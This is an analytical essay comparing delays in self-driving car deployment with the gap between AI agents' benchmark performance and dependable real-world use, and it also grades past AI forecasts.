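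California barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November, and the company then suspended freeway rides everywhere. On 19 November it filed two recalls, one for closed lanes and one for junctions where police direct traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they affected 4,488 cars, the entire fleet.

Nobody was hurt in the closed lanes, but Waymo did not yet have a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Federal investigators are also examining why its cars kept passing stopped school buses. Most of those violations came after the company said it had deployed a fix.

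Tesla is several years behind Waymo. It ran its first taxis with no employee on board in January 2026. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported that the whole Austin fleet seemed to operate that way by August. In September Tesla announced a million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July, according to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. Waymo had passed that total three and a half years earlier. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would average about four injury crashes in a million miles, so Tesla's total is too small for a precise comparison.

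In November, Fort Worth became the seventh city with Tesla taxis that have no monitor on board, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). These taxis are "unsupervised" in the sense that no employee is in the car, but remote staff may still be involved. Private owners are still waiting for unsupervised driving. Tesla may deliver its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, to buyers before the end of 2026, but Dow (2026) points out in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that they could not yet use it.

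Tesla's expansion is some evidence against Dolgov's claim in the Cheeky Pint interview that cars needing human supervision will never naturally evolve into robotaxis. Tesla started with supervised cars and now runs some without a human monitor, although only in a few cities.

### Where the years went

Developers spent much of the time on rare situations. Vincent Vanhoucke, an engineer at Waymo, said in 2025 that something a driver might see once in a lifetime happens to the fleet every week or every month. Waymo equates its 270 million miles with over 300 lifetimes of driving, so at its recent pace the California fleet drives nearly three lifetimes' worth of miles a week, which supports his statement.

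In August 2023, a driverless car in San Francisco got stuck in wet concrete, and ten others stalled in a busy street after losing contact with their remote staff. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had been warning about such cases since 2016. In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, he called it insane to expand without a general solution to them. Waymo has since multiplied its weekly rides about fiftyfold, and its cars still crash much less often than human drivers do, so Marcus underestimated how far engineers could get without a general solution. But failures to handle closed freeway lanes are the kind of problem he warned about.

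Gathering safety evidence was slow too. By early 2020 Waymo had driven 20 million miles, nearly all with safety drivers, and it still had not opened its driverless service to the general public. Waymo now launches faster in new cities, but in Houston it still took six months to go from inviting its first riders, in February 2026, to opening the service to everyone.

#### Remote staff

Waymo also did not have to wait for a car that could handle everything alone, because its cars can stop and request help from remote staff. According to California data reported by Hubbard, they made 161,824 such stops over 33.3 million miles between July and September 2026. That is about one every 200 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter.

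At that rate, the cars complete about 98% of typical 4.25-mile rides without help, or 1.7 nines. Collisions are far rarer. Waymo reported six per million miles, counting even the slightest contact, which is about one in every 39,000 rides, or 4.6 nines. Much of the system's dependability therefore comes from stopping to request help when its confidence is low.

Robotaxis in California averaged about 73 assisted stops an hour. If each stop took two minutes, two or three people could handle them on an average day. These figures don't support a strong version of Karpathy's suggestion that robotaxi companies have moved the driver out of sight rather than removed the driver. But many more people would need to be on call for a bad day, as the San Francisco power cut showed.

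#### Maps, costs and regulators

Waymo's cars drive only inside areas that the company has mapped in detail. Maps make driving easier by recording lanes, signals and known roadworks in advance, but engineers have to keep them current and make new ones for each city. Maps also help less when a road crew changes the layout overnight.

The cars are also expensive. In 2021 John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said a car cost no more than a moderately equipped Mercedes S-Class, which is still a lot for a taxi. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. Costs like these can keep a fleet small even if every car drives perfectly.

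Regulators caused some of the delay in California, which did not approve round-the-clock paid driverless service in San Francisco until August 2023. But regulation can't explain the delay in earlier years, because Arizona had placed few restrictions on driverless cars since 2015, and Waymo's taxis there still mostly kept their safety drivers until 2020.

#### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled the taxi over, dragging her about 20 feet.

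Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. The company later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

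The crash mattered because the injury was severe, the car made it worse, and regulators no longer trusted Cruise to tell them what had happened, even though one crash would barely have changed the company's average safety record. Ford had already given up, closing Argo AI in 2022 with its partner Volkswagen.

### Was the demonstration 1% of the work?

According to Summify's summary of his 2026 talk, Dolgov said that a working demonstration is at best 1% of the work. The summary also describes Google's early drives as "the first 90% of the work", which is probably a garbled reference to the first nine of reliability, meaning 90%.

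The 1% fits Dolgov's other reported remark that each further nine takes about ten times as much effort. If the first nine takes one unit of work, the second takes ten and the third takes 100, so the first is 1/111 of the total, or 0.9%. With a fourth nine, it would be 0.09%. Karpathy, who also spent years on the problem, disagrees. In his march of nines, every nine takes equal work, so the first of four would be 25% of the total.

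Neither figure converts directly into a date. Google's demonstration took a year and a half, and multiplying that by 100 would have predicted a product in about 2160. Dolgov puts the whole effort at about 15 years, so the demonstration took about 10% of the time even if it was 1% of the work. If both percentages are right, the team did about 11 times as much work per year afterwards, which is plausible for a company that grew so much.

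Dolgov also has an interest in the answer. Waymo has a service, while many of its rivals have only demonstrations, so it benefits if investors give demonstrations little weight.

### How large were the overruns?

The table below compares several forecasts with the dates when someone met them. The last column uses the power law for IT timetables, which covers projects that finished more than 8% late.

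| Forecast | Finish line | Months forecast | Months taken | Overrun | Late IT projects that overran at least as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, 2012 | Public rides with a safety driver | 60 | 55 | None | – |
| Brin, 2012 | Public rides with nobody at the wheel | 60 | 96 | 60% | 40% |
| Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides driverless | 60 | Over 122 | Over 100% | Under 24% |
| General Motors, 2017 | First paid rides with nobody at the wheel | 25 | 55 | 120% | 20% |
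| Musk, 2025 | First Tesla taxi with no monitor | 5 | 12 | 140% | 16% |
| Musk, 2019 | First Tesla taxi with no monitor | 20 | 81 | 305% | 5% |
| Musk, 2019 | A million Tesla robotaxis | 20 | Over 91 | Over 350% | Under 4% |

Most of these overruns are several times the typical overrun for software projects, which is about 24%. But they would not be extraordinary among late IT projects, about one in five of which overruns by as much as Cruise did. The result for General Motors also understates the delay, because it counts Cruise's first paid rides in June 2022, which were far short of a launch "at scale", and Cruise never achieved such a launch.

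The comparison is partly unfair to the car companies, because the IT estimates mostly came from organisations that had already decided what to build, whereas several of the car forecasts came before anyone knew how to build the product. But it also makes the companies' record look better than it was, because Ford, Lyft and General Motors all abandoned their programmes, and a table of completion times cannot properly represent projects that never finish. The IT data also leave out most abandoned projects.

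### How much weight can one industry bear?

People discuss self-driving cars so often partly because they were late. A writer looking for a cautionary example would find them even if only one technology in twenty ran this late. The case therefore shows that a ten-year gap between demonstration and product is possible, but not how common such gaps are.

The nine forecasts are also much weaker evidence than nine independent observations would be. Seven date from 2015 to 2019, when the companies were competing for the same engineers and investors and probably all expected cars to handle rare situations soon. If that expectation was wrong, every forecast that relied on it would be wrong too.

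The results also depend heavily on what counts as meeting the forecast. Brin was either 8% early or 60% late, depending on whether a ride with a safety driver counts, and that gap is larger than the typical overrun in software. Companies have tended to relax the standard by celebrating a service in a few mapped districts when they had promised much more, while sceptics have tended to add conditions, such as no remote staff, that were not in some of the original forecasts.

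Driving is also an unusually demanding job for an AI system. Dolgov's talk listed four reasons: mistakes can kill, the car has to decide within milliseconds, there was no ready-made training data comparable to the text on the internet, and developers need high confidence before the first release. An assistant that drafts emails for a person to check faces hardly any of these difficulties. An agent that can empty a company's bank account faces at least two: its mistakes can do serious financial harm, and its developers need high confidence before the first release.

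## How large is the gap for AI agents now, and is it closing?

AI agents are language models that act through tools such as web browsers and code editors. They have improved much faster than self-driving cars did, and their average scores on standard tests have risen steeply. But a customer who wants to stop checking an agent's work also needs to know whether the agent will succeed on the same task tomorrow, and whether it gives any warning when it fails.

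### Repeating the same task

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where an agent can issue refunds and change bookings. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24.

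Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded each instruction in five ways, changed the names and formats that the tools used, and made the tools fail with 20% probability. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. They scored four dimensions of reliability: consistency between runs, robustness to changes, predictability (whether the agent's confidence matches its results) and safety. The overall score is the average of the first three.

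One part of consistency is whether the agent gets the same outcome each time:

C = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

Here T is the number of tasks, and pₜ is the share of runs in which the agent completed task t. A task that the agent completes in all five runs, or in none, scores 1. A task it completes in four of the five runs scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and a task it completes in three scores 0.04.

Two agents that each succeed in 80% of runs can therefore get very different scores. An agent that always completes the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, and its users can learn which tasks to do themselves. If the agent instead completes every task in 80% of attempts, it scores 0.36, and its users have to check everything.

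The second metric is calibration, which is part of predictability. The researchers sort an agent's N results into bands by stated confidence and calculate

P = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |y_b − c_b|

where n_b is the number of results in band b, c_b is the average confidence in that band, and y_b is the share that were correct. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every task but completes only 70% of them has a gap of 0.2 and scores 0.8.

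The newer models were noticeably better calibrated and broke far fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Consistency improved little, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a large model has more ways to attempt a task. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the request. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

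An agent's confidence helps a reviewer decide which results to check only if it is higher when the agent has succeeded than when it has failed. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this, because an agent that succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated if it reports 70% confidence on every task. The newer models got better at telling the two apart on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent did worse. Waymo's cars rely on the same ability when they request help.

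The overall score probably understates the progress that most customers care about. Only a ninth of the score measures whether outcomes are consistent. Another two ninths depend on whether the agent takes the same actions and uses the same amount of computing each time, which may matter to an auditor but not to a passenger who wants the right refund. Most models also scored close to full marks for handling tool failures and changed formats, so those parts of the score had little room to rise.

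An agent also has to become consistent once it is accurate enough. At 80% success, its outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, but at 99% success it must be at least 0.96. The researchers discuss the objection that enough capability would make a separate measure of reliability redundant. The objection has some merit at very high success rates, but most of the agents in the study had not reached those rates.

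The evidence is also limited. The researchers used only 26 tasks from one simulated airline, tried only one agent set-up on each benchmark, and relied on a language model to judge which rules the agents had broken.

### How many months behind is the 80% horizon?

METR's time horizons can be used to estimate the delay in months. Its original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed human experts on two existing collections of tasks and 66 new, shorter ones. For each agent, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the time a human needs. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

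By early 2026 those tasks were almost too easy to measure the best agents. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. In November 2026 it published an update with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

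The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so the ratio between them has stayed roughly constant. If the 50% horizon is four times as long as the 80% horizon, the 80% horizon needs two doublings to reach the same length, which takes about seven months. In general,

delay = doubling time × log₂(h₅₀ / hₚ)

where h₅₀ is the 50% horizon and hₚ is the horizon at the required success rate p. The ratio depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It is 3.1 at 80% success if the agent has a constant failure rate. But METR's measurements of OpenAI's GPT-5, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quoted them, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 5.5.

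| Success rate | Basis for the ratio | Ratio | Delay after the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Constant failure rate | 3.1 | 6 months |
| 80% | METR's measurements of GPT-5 | 5.5 | 9 months |
| 99% (extrapolated) | METR's curve | about 58 | 21 months |
| 99% (extrapolated) | Constant failure rate | 69 | 22 months |
| 99% (extrapolated) | Falling failure rate | about 1,200 | 37 months |

If the trend continues, an agent that succeeds at a task 50% of the time should therefore succeed 80% of the time within about nine months, and 99% of the time in roughly two to three years. The 99% estimate is an extrapolation, because nobody has measured a 99% horizon. With the 4.3-month doubling time from earlier METR data, every delay in the table would be about a fifth longer.

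Errors in the human times affect the delay less than they affect the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies the 50% and 80% horizons by the same factor leaves their ratio unchanged, so the delay stays the same.

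The true delay depends on the length of the task. Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute ones, so a 99% horizon could stay below two minutes for a long time and then pass 30 minutes quite suddenly.

Success rates also vary widely between tasks of the same length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks it always completed could have delegated those immediately. The delay in the table applies to a user who knows only how long a task is.

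The gap between an agent's 50% and 80% horizons can widen in hours while the delay in months stays constant. Suppose an agent's 50% horizon is ten hours and its 80% horizon is two. If both doubled every 3.6 months, its successors a year later would have horizons of about 100 and 20 hours. The gap would have grown from 8 hours to 80, but the 80% horizon would still trail the 50% horizon by the same number of months.

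#### Tasks that need judgment

METR's trend comes mostly from tasks that a computer can mark. Its November update also included tasks that require judgment, and agents did worse on those. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the Princeton study, told the magazine that this did not surprise him.

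These are only two kinds of task, and METR has just begun using them, so there is no trend yet. They are still relevant to AI research, because someone has to decide what is worth testing.

### What agents finish inside AI companies

Real work differs from METR's tasks in ways that make it harder. METR writes its tasks so that a newcomer could do them from the instructions alone, but an employee's request often depends on what was said in last week's meeting or on code that only a few people understand.

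OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports success rates for tasks that the company's researchers delegated to agents. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed over those months, so part of the rise may reflect researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. The change could also hide progress, if researchers gave the newer agents harder tasks of the same length.

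The type of task mattered at least as much as its length. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI's earlier September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, explains how the company judged success. Another AI agent classified each session, and the analysis left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. If failed sessions were more likely than successful ones to end with an uncertain result, the published success rates are too high. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. In the same report, OpenAI declared that it had met its goal of an automated research intern, which it defined as working under human direction.

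The calculation below gives a rough estimate of time horizons from the November figures. It treats the two groups of tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a doubling scale, and fits the type of curve METR uses to each month's pair of success rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | 2 times |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | 2.7 times |
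| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, slightly slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon hardly moved. The 80% estimate is much weaker, because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the data, but it is consistent with success falling less steeply with task length in October than in March. If agents now fail mainly at certain types of work, such as the code that runs finished models, giving them shorter tasks of those types won't help much.

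Even so, OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. Their median daily use in October would have cost $2,400 at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. An agent that fails on most long tasks can still save time if someone competent checks its output.

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The remaining 12% is not the agent's success rate, because engineers may step in on tasks it would have finished, either out of habit or because they have changed their minds about what they want.

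Anthropic's figures have risen fastest. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude counted as leading a task if it completed most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervised, and some of the ratings came from Claude itself. These estimates show a rapid increase in what people delegate under supervision, but they are weak evidence of what people could safely leave unsupervised.

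### Do benchmarks overstate what agents can do at work?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared the companies' data with the horizons that benchmarks would predict. He took the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number, and converted them to METR-style horizons. At 80% success, these were 33 times as long as the horizon he estimated from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. Horizons based on the growth in the *AI 2027* scenario were 111 and 114 times as long.

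Naam also estimated that the best model available on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his figure for OpenAI's internal horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his figure for Google's (about 9 minutes). The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes in the table above. Naam says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks implied.

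Naam acknowledges three objections, one of which is that the ECI may be the wrong starting point. The conversion is certainly unreliable at this level. If he used the same internal figures throughout, his ratio of 33 implies a benchmark horizon of about 6.6 hours at 80% success. An agent with that 80% horizon would have a 50% horizon of at least 20 hours, which is longer than METR's older tasks could reliably measure.

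Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam says he made little use of Anthropic's data because the company has not published enough detail. If Anthropic's agents are much better, comparing the best model in the world with OpenAI's and Google's internal results exaggerates the gap, so the ratios of 133 and 177 are too high. This should affect the ratios of 33 and 41 less, because they compare each company's results with benchmark scores for the models it was using.

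A more serious objection is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A file may be missing, or a researcher's idea may not work. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Under a constant failure rate, that would make its 80% horizon 3.7 times shorter. If 20% were impossible, the 80% horizon would be zero however capable the agent was. METR tries to remove such tasks from its collection, which companies can't do with their own work.

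The two kinds of data also measure human time differently. METR's times come mostly from skilled contractors who were new to the task, and METR thinks professionals who already know the project would be faster. If an experienced employee needs a fifth of a newcomer's time, a task that METR labels as five hours counts as one hour inside a company. That would reduce a 33-fold gap to less than sevenfold. If 15% of the tasks were also impossible, the gap would be less than twofold.

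Nobody has measured either of those numbers, so the gap in ability could be anywhere from small to very large. This makes Naam's comparison weak evidence that METR has overestimated what agents can do on METR's own kind of task. It is much stronger evidence against using METR's horizons to decide what to delegate, because real work includes impossible requests and employees have knowledge that the agent lacks. A research manager who wants four in five tasks to come back finished should delegate tasks that take minutes, even if agents can complete tasks that take hours on benchmarks.

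### Finished work

Companies pay for finished products, so the most direct test of an agent is whether it can deliver one. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's most capable generally available model. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each scored about 21%.

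The success rate rose more than 16-fold in about a year, but the failure rate fell only from 97.5% to 58.7%, which is less than a quarter of one nine. Clients who can quickly judge a finished design might now reasonably try an agent first and hire a person only when it fails. The improvement hardly helps clients who can't judge the work, because more than half of what the agent delivers would still be worse than a professional's.

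Agents can also speed up one part of a job without producing much more of the finished product. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

Unreliable code could cause a gap like this if programmers spend the time they save on finding the agent's mistakes. But the gap could also arise even if the code were perfect. Suppose coding took 36% of the work for each release, and meetings, design and approval took the other 64%. Making coding 2.8 times as fast would cut the total work to 64% + 36%/2.8 = 77% of what it was. The team could then release 30% more often, since 1/0.77 = 1.3. We therefore can't tell from the study's results how much of the shortfall comes from poor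 reliability. The results do suggest that a company that triples its coding speed should not expect to triple its output.

Checking an AI system's work can become the slow part, even when the work is impressive. OpenAI published a set of AI-written mathematical results on 6 October 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, and more corrections followed later that month. Mathematics is one of the easiest fields to check because a computer can verify a proof written in a formal language, while there is no equivalent check for a marketing plan.

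### Why the measures disagree

The gap is closing on some of these measures. Newer models give more accurate confidence estimates, break fewer rules, and complete far more freelance projects and long research tasks than their predecessors. METR's 80% horizon grows about as fast as its 50% horizon, so the delay between them stays constant. Consistency between runs has improved little, and OpenAI's internal 80% horizon seems to have stayed close to 15 minutes.

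Part of the difference comes from how developers train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training process rewards the attempts that succeed. This is easiest for verifiable tasks, where a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Most of METR's tasks are verifiable. Agents did substantially worse when METR had people assess the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring.

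The freelance projects don't fit this explanation well. People have to judge them, yet success on them has risen faster than METR's trend would predict. The success rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about 13 months. At METR's doubling time, that rise would take about 20 months if longer projects became harder at the same rate as METR's tasks do. Many of the projects may depend on skills that agents also learn from verifiable tasks, such as writing working code. Developers may also have found ways to train agents on work that a program can't mark.

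The measures also differ in whether the tasks stay the same. METR and the Princeton researchers can give this year's agents the same tasks as last year's. OpenAI's researchers have no reason to repeat tasks, and when an agent becomes dependable at one job, they will probably try it on a harder one. Their success rate could then stay at 80% while the agents improve at every task. To detect that improvement, OpenAI would have to keep a sample of old requests and run each new model on them.

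For now, the delays of about nine months from 50% to 80% success, and two to three years from 50% to 99%, apply best to work that resembles METR's tasks, which are self-contained, clearly specified and easy for a computer to mark. For a job such as designing a useful test of AI, the delays would start only once an agent could succeed half the time.

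## Which AI milestones came early and which came late?

Self-driving cars are a single case, and it is famous partly because the cars were late. A fairer test of whether AI forecasts are usually too optimistic is to grade every forecast on a list fixed in advance. On most existing lists of this kind, AI abilities arrived roughly on time or early. The clearest late cases are products that were supposed to work without much human help.

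### What AI researchers expected

In 2016 Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. The writer Scott Alexander graded their median forecasts about seven years later in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Six milestones had come earlier than forecast and six were late. Only one, beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, was late enough to fall outside the researchers' 90% range.

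Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and this time all nine milestones that Alexander could grade had come early. The researchers even gave future dates for some milestones that AI had already reached. For example, they expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although it had reached that level in 2019. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and met five milestones that they had expected to take four to ten years.

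The count of nine early milestones and no late ones exaggerates the researchers' pessimism. Every median forecast in the 2022 survey was for 2024 or later, so no milestone could have been late when Alexander did his grading. Better evidence of their pessimism is that they had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. If all 32 milestones had a 10% chance, about three should have happened by then. But a single product met five of the early milestones, so the researchers had one big surprise rather than eight separate ones.

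Alexander suspects that many researchers were giving a number of years that sounded reasonable. Someone who always answers "in about six years" will say 2022 when asked in 2016, and 2028 when asked in 2022. If the milestone arrives in 2023, the first answer is off by one year and the second by five. Between the two surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later, about half the shift this habit alone would produce. The 2016 forecasts may therefore have done well partly by luck.

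The researchers' dates for human-level AI are even harder to trust. When Grace surveyed them in 2016, their median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but their median for every occupation was 2138. By a 2023 survey, the median for human-level AI was 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Compared with the 2061 figure, the forecast moved 14 years earlier in seven years.

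### Forecasting contests

People with better forecasting records were no better at predicting AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate in earlier contests. Three years later AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

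The superforecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50. Both technologies require companies to finance and build plants. These are only two questions, but they suggest that forecasters who are too pessimistic about software can still be too optimistic about construction.

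Enthusiasts' forecasts about AI were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the year's results with forecasts that 421 people, mostly followers of an AI newsletter, made at the end of 2024 and in early 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
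| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

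The forecasters overestimated progress on only one of the five benchmarks. Their largest error about AI itself was underestimating revenue by nearly half.

Forecasts were still too low in 2026. In April, when the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts how long it would be by the end of the year. Their median answer was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

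In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that mostly only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic. He suggests that what they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months. He calls this only a little too optimistic, but an overrun of up to 200% is large.

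Hand-picked lists of predictions make forecasters look worse than complete records do. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions, and only one of the five it had settled by September came true. The annual State of AI Report, which grades all of its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses from 2018 to 2025. Predictions usually become famous because they are extreme, so the famous ones are a poor sample of the whole.

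### How *AI 2027* is doing

The *AI 2027* scenario predicted much faster progress than the researchers' surveys did, and actual progress has been slower than it predicted. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on the scenario's measurable predictions at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario would take about 18 months, an overrun of 54%. Other ways of averaging the same predictions give a pace of 58% to 84%, or an overrun of 72% to 19%. The typical software project overruns by about 24%, which is near the low end of that range.

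Some lateness was likely because the scenario's dates were close to the authors' most likely dates rather than their later medians. The authors graded their own forecasts, fairly strictly. They had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025 and counted 74.5% as the best result. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, counted an 82% score from late September and called the forecast remarkably close.

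The grade for time horizons depends on which version of the forecast you use. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of one central path from the forecasters' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, which contained an error. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, beating the scenario's forecast of $18 billion, and one of the graders later wrote in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had since moved further ahead.

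The scenario's qualitative predictions were more accurate than its numerical ones. It predicted that agents in 2025 would be impressive in chosen examples but unreliable in practice, and that personal assistants would struggle to find users while coding agents began to change programmers' work. Its authors judged these predictions broadly right. Although the scenario anticipated the gap between demonstrations and dependable use, its forecasts for several measures of capability were still too early.

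### Mathematics and exam scores

Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics, where they were far too pessimistic. The researchers Grace surveyed in 2016 expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top journals in 2066, and those she surveyed in 2022 expected it in 2037. AI reached that standard within ten years of the first survey. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that in August 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt conceded a bet he had made against AI writing a paper good enough for those journals.

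Harder problems followed within months. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one before 2026. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave AI a 10% chance of helping to solve another by 2027 and 20% by 2030. OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

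The experts' low odds for 2027 were partly due to how the survey defined a solved problem. It counted a problem as solved only when the Clay institute declared it solved, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that this rule led him to give 2027 only a 2% chance, although he gave 2030 a 40% chance. Under this rule, "not by 2027" will probably be correct, but the rule can't explain Tao's date.

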